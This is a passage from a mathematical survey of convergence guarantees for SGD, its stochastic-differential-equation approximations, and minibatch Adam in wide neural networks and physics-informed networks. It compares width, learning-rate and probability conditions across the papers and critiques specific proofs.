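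If T is finite, one of the three conditions fails at step T. By Markov's inequality, the probability that some weight has moved further than R is at most δ̃ once m is large enough. The probability that the loss has exceeded its cap is about 1/√m, which is also below δ̃ if m is at least of order 1/δ̃². The printed proof derives this second bound by applying an estimate for fixed steps at the random time T. The maximal inequality for supermartingales avoids this problem and gives the same 1/√m. Jin and Wu conclude that T is infinite with probability at least (1 − δ̃)², or about 98% for δ̃ = 0.01.

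### The width and the learning rate

The theorem requires a learning rate of order at most λ/(C⁴B¹²) and a width of order at least

(C⁴d²/λ*²) · log²(N/δ) · max{log(N/δ), C⁴B¹⁸/(δ̃²λ²)}, with N = n₁ + n₂.

The conclusions about SGD then hold with probability at least 1 − 2δ over the starting weights. The first term in the maximum makes K well-conditioned at the start, and the second keeps the neurons close to their starting values during training. Full-batch descent also requires most of the second term. Sampling adds the factor 1/δ̃², which comes from Markov's inequality. The probability δ of bad starting weights appears only inside logarithms.

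With n points of each kind and the summed loss, the product λ*²λ² in the denominator becomes a factor of n⁴ over the fourth power of the eigenvalues. This matches smooth regression, but the powers of B are much more restrictive. B contains log m, so both sides of the width condition depend on m. In two dimensions with δ = 0.01, the condition m ≥ B¹⁸ alone requires about 3 × 10²³ neurons, where B is about 20. The learning rate then contains a factor of 1/B¹², or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. For ReLU⁴, C grows like B³, so the factor C⁸B¹⁸ in the width grows like B⁴².

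### Which expectation the theorem controls

The theorem states that E[L(k)] ≤ (1 − ηλ/2)ᵏ L(0) for every k. The appendix proves this bound only for the restricted expectation E[L(k) 1{T > k}], and then states that the theorem follows when T = ∞. As in the proof of Liu and colleagues, this argument does not bound the unconditional mean E[L(k)].

Suppose 1% of runs leave the region and settle at a loss of L(0). The restricted expectation still goes to zero, but E[L(k)] never falls below 0.01 L(0). E[L(k)] could also be much larger, because the proof does not bound the loss after T. Jin and Wu state their continuous-time theorem in the same way.

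For the runs that never stop, the proof does support a statement almost as strong as the printed one. Dividing the restricted bound by the probability that T is infinite gives

E[L(k) | T = ∞] ≤ (1 − ηλ/2)ᵏ L(0)/(1 − δ̃)².

With δ̃ = 0.01, this is about 2% larger than the theorem's bound. The Adam paper states its minibatch result as a restricted expectation from the outset.

### Nonlinear equations and small eigenvalues

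Jin and Wu expect the theorem to extend to other linear second-order equations and other boundary conditions, but not to nonlinear equations, for which the Gram matrices may not be positive definite. Laziness can also fail. If the equation contains a term u³, the gradient of an interior residual contains 3f(x)²∇f(x), where f(x) is the network's current prediction. That prediction is random at the start, even in an infinitely wide network, and it changes by order one as the network learns the solution. K therefore also changes by order one, however wide the network is.

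For linear equations, earlier work proves part of what Jin and Wu assume about the eigenvalues. Gao and colleagues show that the Gram matrices are positive definite for ReLU³. Xu and colleagues prove the same for the hidden-weight matrix when the activation is analytic, is not a polynomial and satisfies their Lipschitz conditions. If every neuron has a bias, they need only assume that the points are distinct.

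These results do not determine the size of the eigenvalues. Jin and Wu describe doing so as an important open problem. In a fixed domain, adding points brings them closer together and makes their gradients more alike. For tanh, the entries of the limiting matrix are smooth functions of the points, so λ* falls faster than any power of 1/n₁. The required width therefore grows faster than any power of n₁, although the number of points appears in the theorem only inside a logarithm.

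## Stochastic differential equations in place of minibatch steps

Proofs for discrete SGD have to control the effect of one random batch over a step of positive length. A stochastic differential equation (SDE) replaces these steps with continuous time and adds random motion to gradient flow, with the same covariance as the minibatch noise. Several convergence proofs study its solution, a continuous random path, as a model of SGD.

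### Gradient flow with minibatch noise

A minibatch step moves the weights by −η∇L plus a random error with mean zero and covariance η²Q, where Q is the covariance matrix of the minibatch gradient. To imitate this in continuous time, let each step take time η. Brownian motion Z(t) is a continuous random path whose increments over separate time intervals are independent Gaussians, with variance equal to the length of the interval. The equation

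dw = −∇L dt + √η √Q dZ

then moves the weights by about −η∇L over a time η, plus noise of covariance η·η·Q = η²Q. Jin and Wu call this stochastic gradient flow, a name that Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion, in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, had used for a simpler model. Oberweis and Cayci (2025), in *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in the Lazy Training Regime*, use the name in their title, which can also refer to an equation with noise of constant size.

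Here the noise depends on the weights, and the path stops at an exact fit because Q is zero there. Lugosi and Nualart (2024) point out in *Convergence of continuous-time stochastic gradient descent with applications to deep neural networks* that the path can converge to a minimum only if the noise vanishes there.

### Itô's formula and the logarithm of the loss

In a short time dt, Brownian motion typically moves a distance of order √dt, and the square of that distance is of order dt. The second-order term of a Taylor expansion, which ordinary calculus discards, is therefore as large as the drift. Itô's formula keeps it. For a smooth function F of the weights,

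dF = ∇F·dw + (η/2) tr(Q∇²F) dt,

where ∇²F is the matrix of second derivatives and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries.

Lugosi and Nualart apply this to F = log L. The second derivatives of log L are ∇²L/L − ∇L∇Lᵀ/L², so

d log L = −(‖∇L‖²/L) dt + (η/2)(tr(Q∇²L)/L) dt + dM − ½d⟨M⟩.

The random term is dM = √η (∇L/L)·√Q dZ, and ⟨M⟩ is its accumulated variance, which grows at the rate η∇LᵀQ∇L/L².

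Let A be Chatterjee's constant for a ball of radius R around the starting weights, so that ‖∇L‖² ≥ AL there, and let G be the largest value of tr(Q∇²L)/(2L) in the ball. Until the path leaves the ball, integrating and taking exponentials gives

L(t) ≤ L(0) exp(−θt) E(t), with θ = A − ηG and E(t) = exp(M(t) − ½⟨M⟩(t)).

E(t) is a supermartingale with mean at most one. In the simplest case, M = cZ in one dimension, exp(cZ(t)) has mean exp(c²t/2), and subtracting ½⟨M⟩ = c²t/2 in the exponent makes the mean exactly one. In general, Itô's formula gives dE = E dM, which has no drift. The restricted expectation of the loss therefore decays at least as fast as exp(−θt) if η is below A/G.

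The logarithm is convenient because the noise shrinks along with the loss, so every term in d log L is a ratio that stays bounded as L goes to zero. Itô's formula also produces the correction −½d⟨M⟩. Applying the formula to L itself could bound the mean, but the logarithm also describes individual runs. By the maximal inequality, E(t) has at most a 1% chance of ever exceeding 100, so with probability at least 99%, the loss stays below 100·L(0)exp(−θt) while the path is in the ball.

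Azuma's inequality, which Allen-Zhu and colleagues applied to log L, requires a bound on the largest possible step. The exponential supermartingale does not need this bound because its correction depends on the actual variance of the noise.

### Staying in the ball

The path-length argument of the discrete proofs does not carry over, because a Brownian path has infinite length. Lugosi and Nualart bound the distance from the start instead. They treat the drift and the noise separately, using the fact that the mean squared size of the noise integral is η times the integral of the mean of tr(Q). With D for the largest value of tr(Q)/(4L) in the ball, the probability of leaving is at most

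p = (2√L(0)/(R√θ)) · (1 + √(ηG/θ) + √(ηD)).

If θ > 0, ηD ≤ ¼ and p < 1, the path converges to an exact fit inside the ball with probability at least 1 − p.

At η = 0, the condition p < 1 becomes Chatterjee's criterion, 4L(0) < R²A. Gradient flow then converges with certainty, but the theorem still guarantees convergence only with probability at least 1 − p, because the proof applies Markov's inequality to a path that is no longer random. Lugosi and Nualart conjecture that the true failure probability goes to zero with η. A restart argument proves this when G and D are finite. For small η, the noisy path follows the gradient flow closely up to any fixed time. We can choose that time late enough that the loss is as small as we like while the path is still well inside the ball. Applying the theorem again from that point then gives a small p.

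They apply the theorem to deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices with no activation in between. The output is linear in the input, but the loss is not convex in the weights. The labels must be an exact linear function of the inputs, whose covariance matrix must be positive definite. The starting weights follow Chatterjee's example, with output weights of at least some large number N. As before, A grows at least like N², so a large enough N makes p as small as desired. However, if all the output weights are of order N, the bounds on G and D grow like N⁴ and N², and the permitted η shrinks like 1/N².

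Lugosi and Nualart could not verify the noise conditions for nonlinear networks in the same generality as Chatterjee's criterion. Oberweis and Cayci report that a later version of the paper includes results for nonlinear deep networks.

### A step condition that tightens with width

Jin and Wu prove a stochastic gradient flow theorem for wide physics-informed networks alongside their discrete one. They use the same stopping time, including the cap L ≤ √m L(0), and obtain the same width condition. The activation needs one more Lipschitz derivative than in the discrete theorem because Itô's formula involves the second derivatives of the loss, so ReLU⁴ no longer qualifies but ReLU⁵ does.

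The condition on η is stricter. It requires η to be at most of order

λ / (C³B⁹(CB³ + m^¼√L(0))),

so in very wide networks the permitted step shrinks like m^(−1/4), apart from the slow growth of B and C. Making the network 10,000 times wider divides it by ten. The discrete theorem has no such factor.

The factor comes from the bound on the curvature term. The second derivatives of L are JᵀJ + Σᵢ rᵢ∇²rᵢ. The second part has m blocks, one per neuron, each with norm of order √(L/m) if we leave out B and C. Jin and Wu bound the whole matrix by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This combines all m blocks and gives √L, which can reach m^¼√(L(0)) under the cap. The corresponding error in the discrete proof contains √L/√m, so under the same cap it shrinks as the network grows.

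The tightening results only from the choice of norm. The trace inequality they use needs only the spectral norm. For the second part, this norm is of order √(L/m), which is at most √L(0)/m^¼ under the cap. With the spectral norm, the curvature bound requires only η of order λ/(C⁴B¹²), as in the discrete theorem.

A second condition makes η proportional to δ̃², where δ̃ controls the probability of leaving the region. Reducing δ̃ from 10% to 1% therefore divides the permitted step by 100, whereas in the discrete theorem δ̃ affects only the width. This is because Jin and Wu bound the noise in the neuron that moves furthest by the noise in the whole weight vector, which does not shrink with width. Each neuron's share of the noise variance is only of order 1/m. Bounding fourth moments before summing over neurons would make the noise term shrink like m^(−1/4) when η is small enough, so a wide network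 could meet this condition without smaller steps.

### Output scaling and a first-exit time

Oberweis and Cayci follow Chizat and colleagues in multiplying the network's output by a factor α to obtain the lazy regime. They divide the gradient of the loss by α², so the predictions change at a rate that does not depend on α, while the weights move at a rate of order 1/α. The initial output is zero, and the loss must be smooth and μ-strongly convex in the predictions.

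Let κ be a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of K, computed from the unscaled output, within a distance r of the start. The first-exit time τ is the first moment at which the weights go further than r. Before τ, the drift alone would make the loss decay at the rate 2μκ. The curvature assumption states that the Itô term cancels at most half of this, which leaves

E[L(t) 1{τ > t}] ≤ exp(−μκt) L(0)

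when the lowest possible loss is zero. For tanh networks with the squared loss, both sides of the assumption grow like α², so in effect it is an upper limit on η.

The probability of ever leaving the ball is of order 1/(αr), so K stays non-degenerate with high probability when α is large. For one hidden layer with the usual 1/√m scaling, r grows like √m and the bound becomes order 1/(α√m), so width has the same effect as output scaling. For deep networks, the region where K stays well-conditioned comes from the 2019 paper of Du, Lee and colleagues.

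Oberweis and Cayci state that their main theorem bounds only a restricted expectation. A further theorem bounds the unconditional mean by adding a term of order α^(−1/q), for any q > 1, to account for the runs that leave. The proof does not support this second bound, because it uses the curvature assumption after τ, where the assumption may fail. It also replaces a power of E(t) by a multiple of E(t), although the mean of the power can grow without limit.

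Their regression experiment used 800 Gaussian inputs in 16 dimensions. Each label was the output of a single tanh neuron with random weights, plus Gaussian noise of variance one. The trained network had 600 tanh neurons and fixed output weights, so it had 9,600 trainable weights. They simulated the SDE for α = 1/8, 8, 32 and 256, with η and the time step both set to 0.01. Because the time step equals η, each simulated step is an SGD step with Gaussian noise in place of minibatch noise.

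With larger α, the weights stayed closer to their starting values. The smallest eigenvalue of K, initially 0.01122, seemed to level off at a positive value for the three larger settings but kept falling slowly for α = 1/8. This agrees with the theory. The loss decayed slowly, which Oberweis and Cayci attribute to the small eigenvalue. They appear to have squared that eigenvalue by mistake in their reference curve, exp(−λ²t) with λ = 0.01122, since λ² in their proof is already the bound on the eigenvalue. If so, the curve decays about 90 times too slowly.

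Oberweis and Cayci also write that they know of no result guaranteeing a positive smallest eigenvalue for SGD or its continuous version, but such results already existed. The SGD theorem of Liu and colleagues shows that K stays well-conditioned on most runs, as does the corrected 2019 theorem of Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, which Oberweis and Cayci cite for a different point. Jin and Wu had proved eigenvalue bounds for both SGD and stochastic gradient flow two months earlier. Oberweis and Cayci's contribution is to extend the continuous-time result to a wider class of losses and to deep networks.

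### From the equation back to SGD

The Brownian motion in the SDE is independent of the batches that SGD draws, so the SDE cannot follow an individual run. Li, Tai and E (2015) prove in *Stochastic modified equations and adaptive stochastic gradient algorithms* that the SDE is a weak approximation of SGD, which compares distributions. For a suitable smooth function φ and a fixed time span T, the mean of φ under SGD differs from its mean under the SDE by at most a constant times η. *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I* (2018) contrasts this with a strong approximation, which must hold path by path.

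The constant can depend on T, so the approximation does not carry a statement about all time over to SGD. The following example shows how far apart the two can be. Take one weight w, predictions xᵢw on two examples with x₁² = 1.1 and x₂² = 0.9, labels of zero and batches of one. The loss is w², and the minibatch gradient is 2.2w or 1.8w. With η = 1.5, SGD multiplies w by −2.3 or −1.7, so it diverges whichever examples it draws. The SDE is

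dw = −2w dt + 0.2√1.5 w dZ,

and its solution goes to zero with probability one. Lugosi and Nualart's theorem applies, with θ = 3.94 and ηD = 0.015, and p can be as small as we like because the constants are the same in a ball of any radius.

The SDE does not reproduce the instability because Itô's formula keeps only part of the second-order effect of a step. The mean squared length of a minibatch gradient is ‖∇L‖² + tr(Q). In discrete time, both terms can raise the loss at order η², but the SDE keeps only tr(Q). Even full-batch descent, which has no minibatch noise, diverges in this example when η is above 1, so this divergence cannot be predicted from any condition on the noise.

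For small η and a finite time, the approximation could show that SGD reaches a chosen loss, as in the transfer argument of Polaczyk and Cyranka, but this does not require the noise. *Error analysis for stochastic gradient optimization schemes using modified equations* (2024) notes that gradient flow, which has no noise, is also accurate to order η in this weak sense. Reaching order η² requires both the noise and a modified loss that depends on η. The same paper seeks error bounds that do not grow with T, under additional conditions. Such a bound would still leave an error of order η at late times, so it would not prove that the loss of SGD goes to zero at a fixed learning rate.

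The covariance Q also assumes that SGD draws each batch independently of the earlier ones. In practice, training often shuffles the examples and uses each one once per pass, which makes the batches within a pass dependent. *Modified Equations for Stochastic Optimization* (2025) develops a separate diffusion approximation for sampling without replacement.

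## Adam with minibatches

SGD moves the weights by a fixed multiple of the current minibatch gradient. Adam, one of the most widely used optimisers, averages gradients over many steps and gives each weight its own learning rate. Kingma and Ba introduced it in *Adam* (2014), with a convergence theorem that assumes convex losses and a learning rate that shrinks like 1/√k. Reddi, Kale and Kumar found an error in the proof four years later, and the theorem would not apply to neural networks anyway because their losses are not convex. *Global Convergence of Adaptive Gradient Methods for An Over-parameterized Neural Network* (2019) covers related methods for wide networks. In 2026 Yihang Gao, a co-author of the 2023 full-batch proof for PINNs, proved in *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Adam for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* that Adam with minibatches can bring the training loss of a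 wide network to zero.

The main theorem concerns regression using a network with one hidden layer of tanh neurons and the usual factor 1/√m. Training changes both layers. The loss is the average of ½rᵢ² over the n examples, so the eigenvalues of K are n times smaller than under the summed loss.

The inputs only have to be distinct for λ₀ to be positive. To show this, Gao chooses hidden weights w for which w·x is zero on one input and very large on all the others. The derivative of tanh vanishes at large arguments, so only the input with w·x = 0 contributes to any linear relation between the gradients, and its coefficient must be zero.

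### The two moving averages

Let g(j) be the minibatch derivative with respect to one weight at step j. Adam keeps two averages for each weight:

- p(k), the average of g(0), …, g(k) with weights proportional to β₁ᵏ⁻ʲ
- v(k), the average of g(0)², …, g(k)² with weights proportional to β₂ᵏ⁻ʲ

The update is

w(k+1) = w(k) − η p(k) / (√v(k) + ε).

Here ε is a damping constant, not a target loss. Kingma and Ba's default settings are β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999, η = 0.001 and ε = 10⁻⁸, so p averages over roughly the last ten steps and v over roughly the last thousand.

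With so little damping, multiplying all gradients by a constant hardly changes the update. This prevents convergence to an exact fit when η is constant, although Kingma and Ba count it as an advantage. For L = ½w² with β₁ = β₂ = 0 and the default η and ε, almost every step has length 0.001, even when the gradient is small, so w eventually alternates between about 0.0005 and −0.0005. Very close to zero, the update multiplies w by about 1 − η/ε, so w converges to zero only if η/ε is below 2.

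Gao keeps this ratio fixed by setting ε = ε̄/√m and η = η̄ε. The update becomes

w(k+1) = w(k) − η̄ D(k) p(k),

where w and p now stand for the vectors of all weights and averages, and D is a diagonal matrix with entries ε/(√v + ε), which lie between 0 and 1. With full batches, each derivative is at most of order √(L/m). If ε̄ is a large enough multiple of √L, every entry of D is therefore at least ½.

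### A biased update from an unbiased gradient

With minibatches, Adam uses the current batch to compute both the gradient and part of its rescaling. Suppose three examples have derivatives 4, −1 and −1 with respect to some weight. Their mean is ⅔, so the weight should decrease. With β₁ = β₂ = 0, no damping and batches of one, Adam uses only the sign of the derivative. It moves the weight by −η for the first example and by +η for each of the other two, so on average the weight increases by η/3 per step.

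This bias is small when β₂ is close to 1. If β₂ = 0.999 and v was 6 before the step, the mean of the three squared gradients, the weight decreases by 0.2716η on average, compared with 0.2722η when rescaling by the old v alone. Heavy damping also reduces the bias, because it makes the denominator nearly the same for every batch.

Momentum, the averaging of gradients in p, causes a separate problem. Most of p comes from earlier batches and earlier weights, so its mean over the next batch is not the current gradient, even without rescaling.

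### Full batches and a Lyapunov function

With full batches only momentum requires new work. D still depends on the current gradient, but its entries are positive, so D∇L always makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with ∇L. The full-batch theorem therefore allows any β₁ and β₂ from 0 up to but not including 1. Up to constants, it requires

- ε̄ ≥ √log(2/δ) and η̄ ≤ 1 − β₁
- m ≥ log(n/δ)/λ₀ + log(2/δ)/λ₀².

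With probability at least 1 − δ over the starting weights, L(k) ≤ (1 − cη̄λ₀)ᵏL(0) for every k, and the weights converge to an exact fit.

The loss itself can rise on some steps, because p may still point in an old direction when the weights reach a minimum and carry them past it. Gao therefore tracks a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls at every step even when the loss does not:

Φ(k) = L(k) + (4η̄/(1 − β₁)) ‖p(k) − ∇L(k)‖².

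Let e = p − ∇L denote the lag. In one step, the loss changes by at most −½η̄ ∇L·D∇L + 2η̄‖e‖², and ‖e‖² is multiplied by β₁, apart from a small term from the change in ∇L. The decrease in ‖e‖², multiplied by its coefficient in Φ, is about 4η̄‖e‖², which more than offsets the possible rise in the loss. The PL inequality then gives Φ(k+1) ≤ (1 − η̄λ₀/32)Φ(k). At the first step p equals ∇L, so Φ(0) = L(0).

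The rest follows the pattern of the Gram-matrix proof. The smallest eigenvalue of K stays above λ₀/4 as long as the parameters move at most a distance of order √(mλ₀) and the output weights stay bounded. Because Φ falls at every step, the differences of √Φ telescope and bound the length of the whole path by 32√(L(0)/λ₀). The path stays within this distance if m is at least of order L(0)/λ₀². A concentration inequality bounds L(0) by order log(2/δ), whereas Markov's inequality would give order 1/δ.

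For n = 1,000, λ₀ = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the width condition requires about 5 million neurons, ignoring constants. This value of λ₀ is optimistic because it equals the upper bound of 1/n, which follows from the diagonal entries of K∞ adding up to at most 1.

### The minibatch theorem

Now let each step use b examples, drawn without replacement and independently of earlier steps. The conditions involve the quantity

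ρ_b = 1 + (n − b) / (b(n − 1)λ₀),

which measures the sampling noise. Up to constants, the theorem requires

- ε̄ ≥ √(log(2/δ)/δ)
- 1 − β₂ ≤ (1 − β₁) / (ρ_b log(ρ_b/((1 − β₁)λ₀δ))), with η̄ of the same order as 1 − β₂
- m ≥ log(n/δ)/λ₀ + log(2/δ)/(δλ₀²).

β₁ can again take any fixed value below 1. With probability at least 1 − δ/2 over the starting weights, there is then an event G, with probability at least 1 − δ/2 over the batches, such that

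E[L(k) 1{G}] ≤ C(1 − cη̄λ₀)ᵏ L(0) for every k.

The expectation is over the batches, with the starting weights held fixed.

In the example above, the width rises to about 500 million neurons. With β₁ = 0.9 and again ignoring constants, 1 − β₂ can be at most roughly 0.000005 for batches of one, 0.0002 for batches of 32 and 0.002 for batches of 256. Gao notes that requiring β₂ to be closer to 1 than β₁ agrees with the default settings. However, these limits require the average v to cover at least about 150 passes through the data at all three batch sizes, while at the default β₂ it covers 32 passes with batches of 32.

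### What a restricted expectation guarantees

The bound on E[L(k) 1{G}] has the same form as the theorem of Oymak and Soltanolkotabi. It is weaker than a bound on the mean loss, but it still says a good deal about a single run. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the loss at step k exceeds a level a is at most

δ/2 + C(1 − cη̄λ₀)ᵏ L(0)/a.

The second term goes to zero with more training, but under the theorem, the first shrinks only if the network is wider, the damping is stronger, and β₂ is closer to 1.

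Adding up the second term over all later steps gives a bound that covers them all at once. The sum is a geometric series, so the bound grows only by a factor of 1/(cη̄λ₀). On almost every run in G, the weights also converge to an exact fit. There is no bound for runs outside G.

Because G depends on future batches, Gao proves the contraction on the larger event that the process has not yet stopped, and restricts the result to G only at the end. This restriction cannot increase the expectation, since the loss is never negative.

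### Batch size and ρ_b

For a sample drawn without replacement, the variance of the minibatch gradient is (n − b)/(b(n − 1)) times the variance of the single-example gradients. The latter is at most a multiple of L, and where K is well-conditioned the PL inequality bounds L by 2‖∇L‖²/λ₀. Together these give

E‖g − ∇L‖² ≤ C(ρ_b − 1)‖∇L‖².

This is the strong growth condition of *Fast and Faster Convergence of SGD for Over-Parameterized Models* with a constant of order ρ_b.

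The number of steps in the SGD bound discussed below is proportional to ρ_b, so the number of single-example gradients is proportional to bρ_b. The table uses n = 1,000.

| Batch size | ρ_b for λ₀ = 0.001 | bρ_b | ρ_b for λ₀ = 0.0001 | bρ_b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1001 | 1001 | 10,001 | 10,001 |
| 32 | 31.3 | 1001 | 304 | 9,722 |
| 256 | 3.9 | 1001 | 30.1 | 7,703 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1000 | 1 | 1,000 |

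According to this bound, minibatches cannot reduce total computation compared with full batches. When λ₀ = 1/n, its largest possible value, every batch size requires about the same amount of computation. For smaller λ₀, full batches require the least computation.

A constant such as ρ_b probably does not describe ordinary training. *Aiming towards the minimizers* reports that the ratio of E‖g‖² to ‖∇L‖² grew almost linearly during training for a network trained on MNIST with batches of 512. This suggests that no constant bounds the ratio. The experiment used cross-entropy, which cannot reach zero at finite weights, so it does not contradict the theorem for the squared loss.

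### An auxiliary network and a virtual iterate

The loss has bounded second derivatives only while the output weights aₛ stay bounded, but an average over the next batch includes batches that would move the weights out of this region. Jin and Wu's proof had a gap here. Gao replaces each aₛ by ψ(aₛ), where ψ is a fixed smooth function that equals aₛ when |aₛ| ≤ 2 and is zero when |aₛ| ≥ 3. The loss of this auxiliary network has bounded second derivatives everywhere. If Adam trains both networks from the same start with the same batches, their weights agree as long as no |aₛ| exceeds 2. On G, none exceeds 3/2, so the result also holds for the original network.

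To deal with momentum, the proof follows a virtual iterate instead of the weights themselves. With β₁ = 0.9, a gradient contributes 10% of its total effect to the current step, 9% to the next, and so on. The virtual iterate adds the movement still to come from past gradients:

z(k) = w(k) − η̄ c(k) D(k−1) p(k−1).

The coefficient c(k) is at most β₁/(1 − β₁) and approaches this value as training proceeds. If D were constant, the old gradients would cancel and z would move at each step by a multiple of −η̄Dg(k), with the multiple tending to 1, so z would behave like SGD without momentum.

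D does change, but slowly if β₂ is close to 1. Gao splits it into a part that depends only on past batches and a remainder that also involves the current one. The first part is fixed before the draw, so multiplying the minibatch gradient by it causes no bias. With enough damping, the squared length of the mean remainder is at most of order

((1 − β₂)ρ_b/(1 − β₁)) ‖∇L‖².

This has to be small compared with ‖∇L‖², which explains the condition on β₂ except for its logarithm. The logarithm comes from requiring v to stay bounded at every step. A single running average of the sampled squared residuals bounds v for all weights at once, so the proof needs no union bound over the weights.

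The Lyapunov function is now L(z(k)) plus a multiple of ‖p(k−1)‖², and on average it contracts by a factor of 1 − cη̄λ₀ per step. This argument does not apply at the start, because v(0) = g(0)² whatever β₂ is, so the bias of the three-example calculation appears in full. The influence of the current batch on v falls to order 1 − β₂ only after about 0.7/(1 − β₂) steps, or about 700 at the default β₂. Since η̄ is of order 1 − β₂, the weights cannot move far in that time, and the mean loss grows by at most a constant factor.

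### Where the factor 1/δ comes from

Gao stops the process at the first step after the start-up phase where one of three bounds fails. The Lyapunov function must stay below a geometrically decaying bound that starts at S, the running average of squared residuals must stay below a multiple of S, and the weights must stay within half the permitted distance of their starting values.

By the maximal inequality, the Lyapunov function exceeds its limit with probability at most of order L(0)/S. Because L(0) can be of order log(2/δ), keeping this probability below δ requires S to be of order log(2/δ)/δ. The damping must be large enough for losses up to S, which adds a factor of 1/√δ to ε̄.

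The width condition comes from the third bound. The proof splits the movement of z into its mean given the past and a random part with mean zero. It shows that the expected value of z's largest squared distance from its starting point is at most of order L(0)/λ₀. The square of the permitted distance is of order mλ₀, so the probability that z moves farther than permitted is at most of order L(0)/(mλ₀²). The second term of the width condition keeps this probability below δ.

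Jin and Wu's width grows like 1/δ̃² because they apply Markov's inequality to the path length, using a bound on its mean. Gao instead bounds the mean squares of the path length and of the movement of individual neurons. By Minkowski's inequality, the root-mean-square of a sum is at most the sum of the root-mean-squares, so the bound on the mean squared path length is of the same order as the square of Jin and Wu's bound on the mean. Applying Markov's inequality to the squared length then gives a width that grows like 1/δ.

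### Comparison with SGD and the role of damping

Gao remarks that, under the same local conditions, plain SGD with a learning rate of order 1/ρ_b reduces the expected loss by a fraction of order λ₀/ρ_b per step. This follows from the one-step bound for smooth losses, where ρ_b limits the noise term. For regression, the remark assumes that the weights are still in the region where K is well-conditioned and the loss is smooth, but for PINNs Gao proves that most SGD runs stay in that region. The comparable theorem in *Fast and Faster Convergence of SGD for Over-Parameterized Models* assumes the PL inequality and strong growth everywhere.

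Adam's guaranteed rate is lower than SGD's by a factor of 1 − β₁ and a logarithmic factor. With batches of 32 in the running example, Adam's bound requires about 170 times as many steps as SGD's, ignoring constants. Increasing β₁ makes the bound worse, although practitioners use momentum to speed up training. Gao states that the results show no acceleration from momentum and no advantage of Adam over SGD.

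The damping makes such an advantage unlikely to appear in this analysis. At the smallest permitted width in the running example, ε is about 0.001, or 100,000 times the default. A wider network allows a smaller ε, but its derivatives shrink in the same proportion, so the rescaling is no more adaptive. After the start-up phase, all entries of D lie between a positive constant and 1, and they approach 1 as the gradients vanish. The theorem therefore covers Adam only where it is close to SGD with momentum. It doesn't apply to the nearly scale-free updates that Kingma and Ba describe, in which weights with very different gradients can take steps of similar size.

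### The extra factors of dimension for PINNs

The same proof works for a tanh PINN that solves Poisson's equation, with additional factors of the input dimension d. The Laplacian multiplies each neuron's contribution by the squared length of its hidden weight vector, which is typically of order d. The table compares the conditions for minibatches, up to constants, where N is the total number of points and ℓ = d² + log²(md²/(δλ₀)).

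| Quantity | Regression | PINN |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate η̄ | 1 − β₂ | (1 − β₂)/d² |
| Damping ε̄ | √(log(2/δ)/δ) | d√(ℓ log(2/δ)/δ) |
| Width | log(n/δ)/λ₀ + log(2/δ)/(δλ₀²) | ℓ·(log(N/δ)/λ₀ + d² log(2/δ)/(δλ₀²)) |

Interior and boundary points are sampled in separate batches, and the noisier group determines ρ_b. The interior term has an extra factor of d², and the boundary term includes the weight γ of the boundary condition. Suppose there are 1,000 interior and 100 boundary points in two dimensions, with γ = 1, λ₀ = 0.001 and batches of 32 from each group. Then ρ_b is about 122, and using every boundary point at every step would not reduce it because the interior group is noisier.

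In two dimensions with δ = 0.01 and λ₀ = 0.001, the width condition requires about 4 × 10¹² neurons. In Jin and Wu's condition, the factor B¹⁸ alone required about 3 × 10²³. B bounds the largest starting weight vector, and their proof uses this bound for every neuron. Gao uses the average over neurons wherever possible, and the largest neuron enters only through ℓ. Gao also proves that the limiting Gram matrix is positive definite whenever the points are distinct, so the theorem does not need to assume it.

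## How width, activation and learning rate enter the guarantees

The seven results use different scalings, so their conditions are hard to compare directly. The table converts most of them to the scaling of the first section, with a factor 1/√m in the output and a loss that sums over the n examples. With this scaling, the entries of the limiting Gram matrix in regression are at most of order one, so λ₀ is at most a constant. The table omits constants, logarithms and powers of the input dimension. In it, δ is the probability that a run fails because of how batches are sampled.

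| Result | Method and network | Data | Width | Learning rate | Effect of δ | What converges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | SGD, ReLU, depth H | Inputs at least φ apart | n²⁵H¹²/(bφ⁸) | bφ/(n⁵H²) | Failure is rarer than any power of 1/m | Loss of a single run |
| Liu and colleagues | SGD, smooth, any depth | λ₀ > 0 | n⁵/(λ₀⁴δ²) for one hidden layer with fixed output weights | bλ₀/n³ | Width grows like 1/δ² | Mean loss over runs still in the ball |
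| An and Lu | SGD, smooth, any depth | A ball where 4L(0) < R²α | Any | Set by curvature and noise in the ball | Initial loss must shrink like δ² | Loss of almost every run that stays in the ball |
| Polaczyk and Cyranka | SGD, ReLU, one hidden layer | Random points on a sphere | n^1.25, with LeCun initialisation | Small enough, no formula | Learning rate shrinks by an unknown amount | Loss of a single run, down to ε at one chosen time |
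| Jin and Wu (2025) | SGD for a PINN, smooth or ReLU⁴ and above, one hidden layer | Positive definite limits, assumed | n⁴/(λ₀⁴δ²) | λ₀/n² | Width grows like 1/δ² | Mean loss over runs not yet stopped |
| Oberweis and Cayci | SDE, smooth, any depth, output multiplied by α | λ₀ > 0 | α√m of order 1/δ for one hidden layer, with the data fixed | Capped by a curvature assumption | Width grows like 1/δ² at fixed α | Mean loss before the first exit |
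| Gao | Adam, tanh, one hidden layer | Distinct inputs | n²/(λ₀²δ) | bλ₀/n² for fixed β₁ | Width grows like 1/δ | Mean loss on one good event |

### Width and the size of λ₀

Several of these papers average the loss over the examples, which divides K by n. This can hide the dependence of their width conditions on n. In *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Adam for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, the required width for regression is of order 1/λ₀² for a fixed δ, where λ₀ is defined for the averaged loss. This λ₀ is at most 1/n, so the width is at least of order n². The condition in Jin and Wu's 2025 theorem contains the fourth power of 1/λ₀, so the same reasoning gives a width of at least order n⁴.

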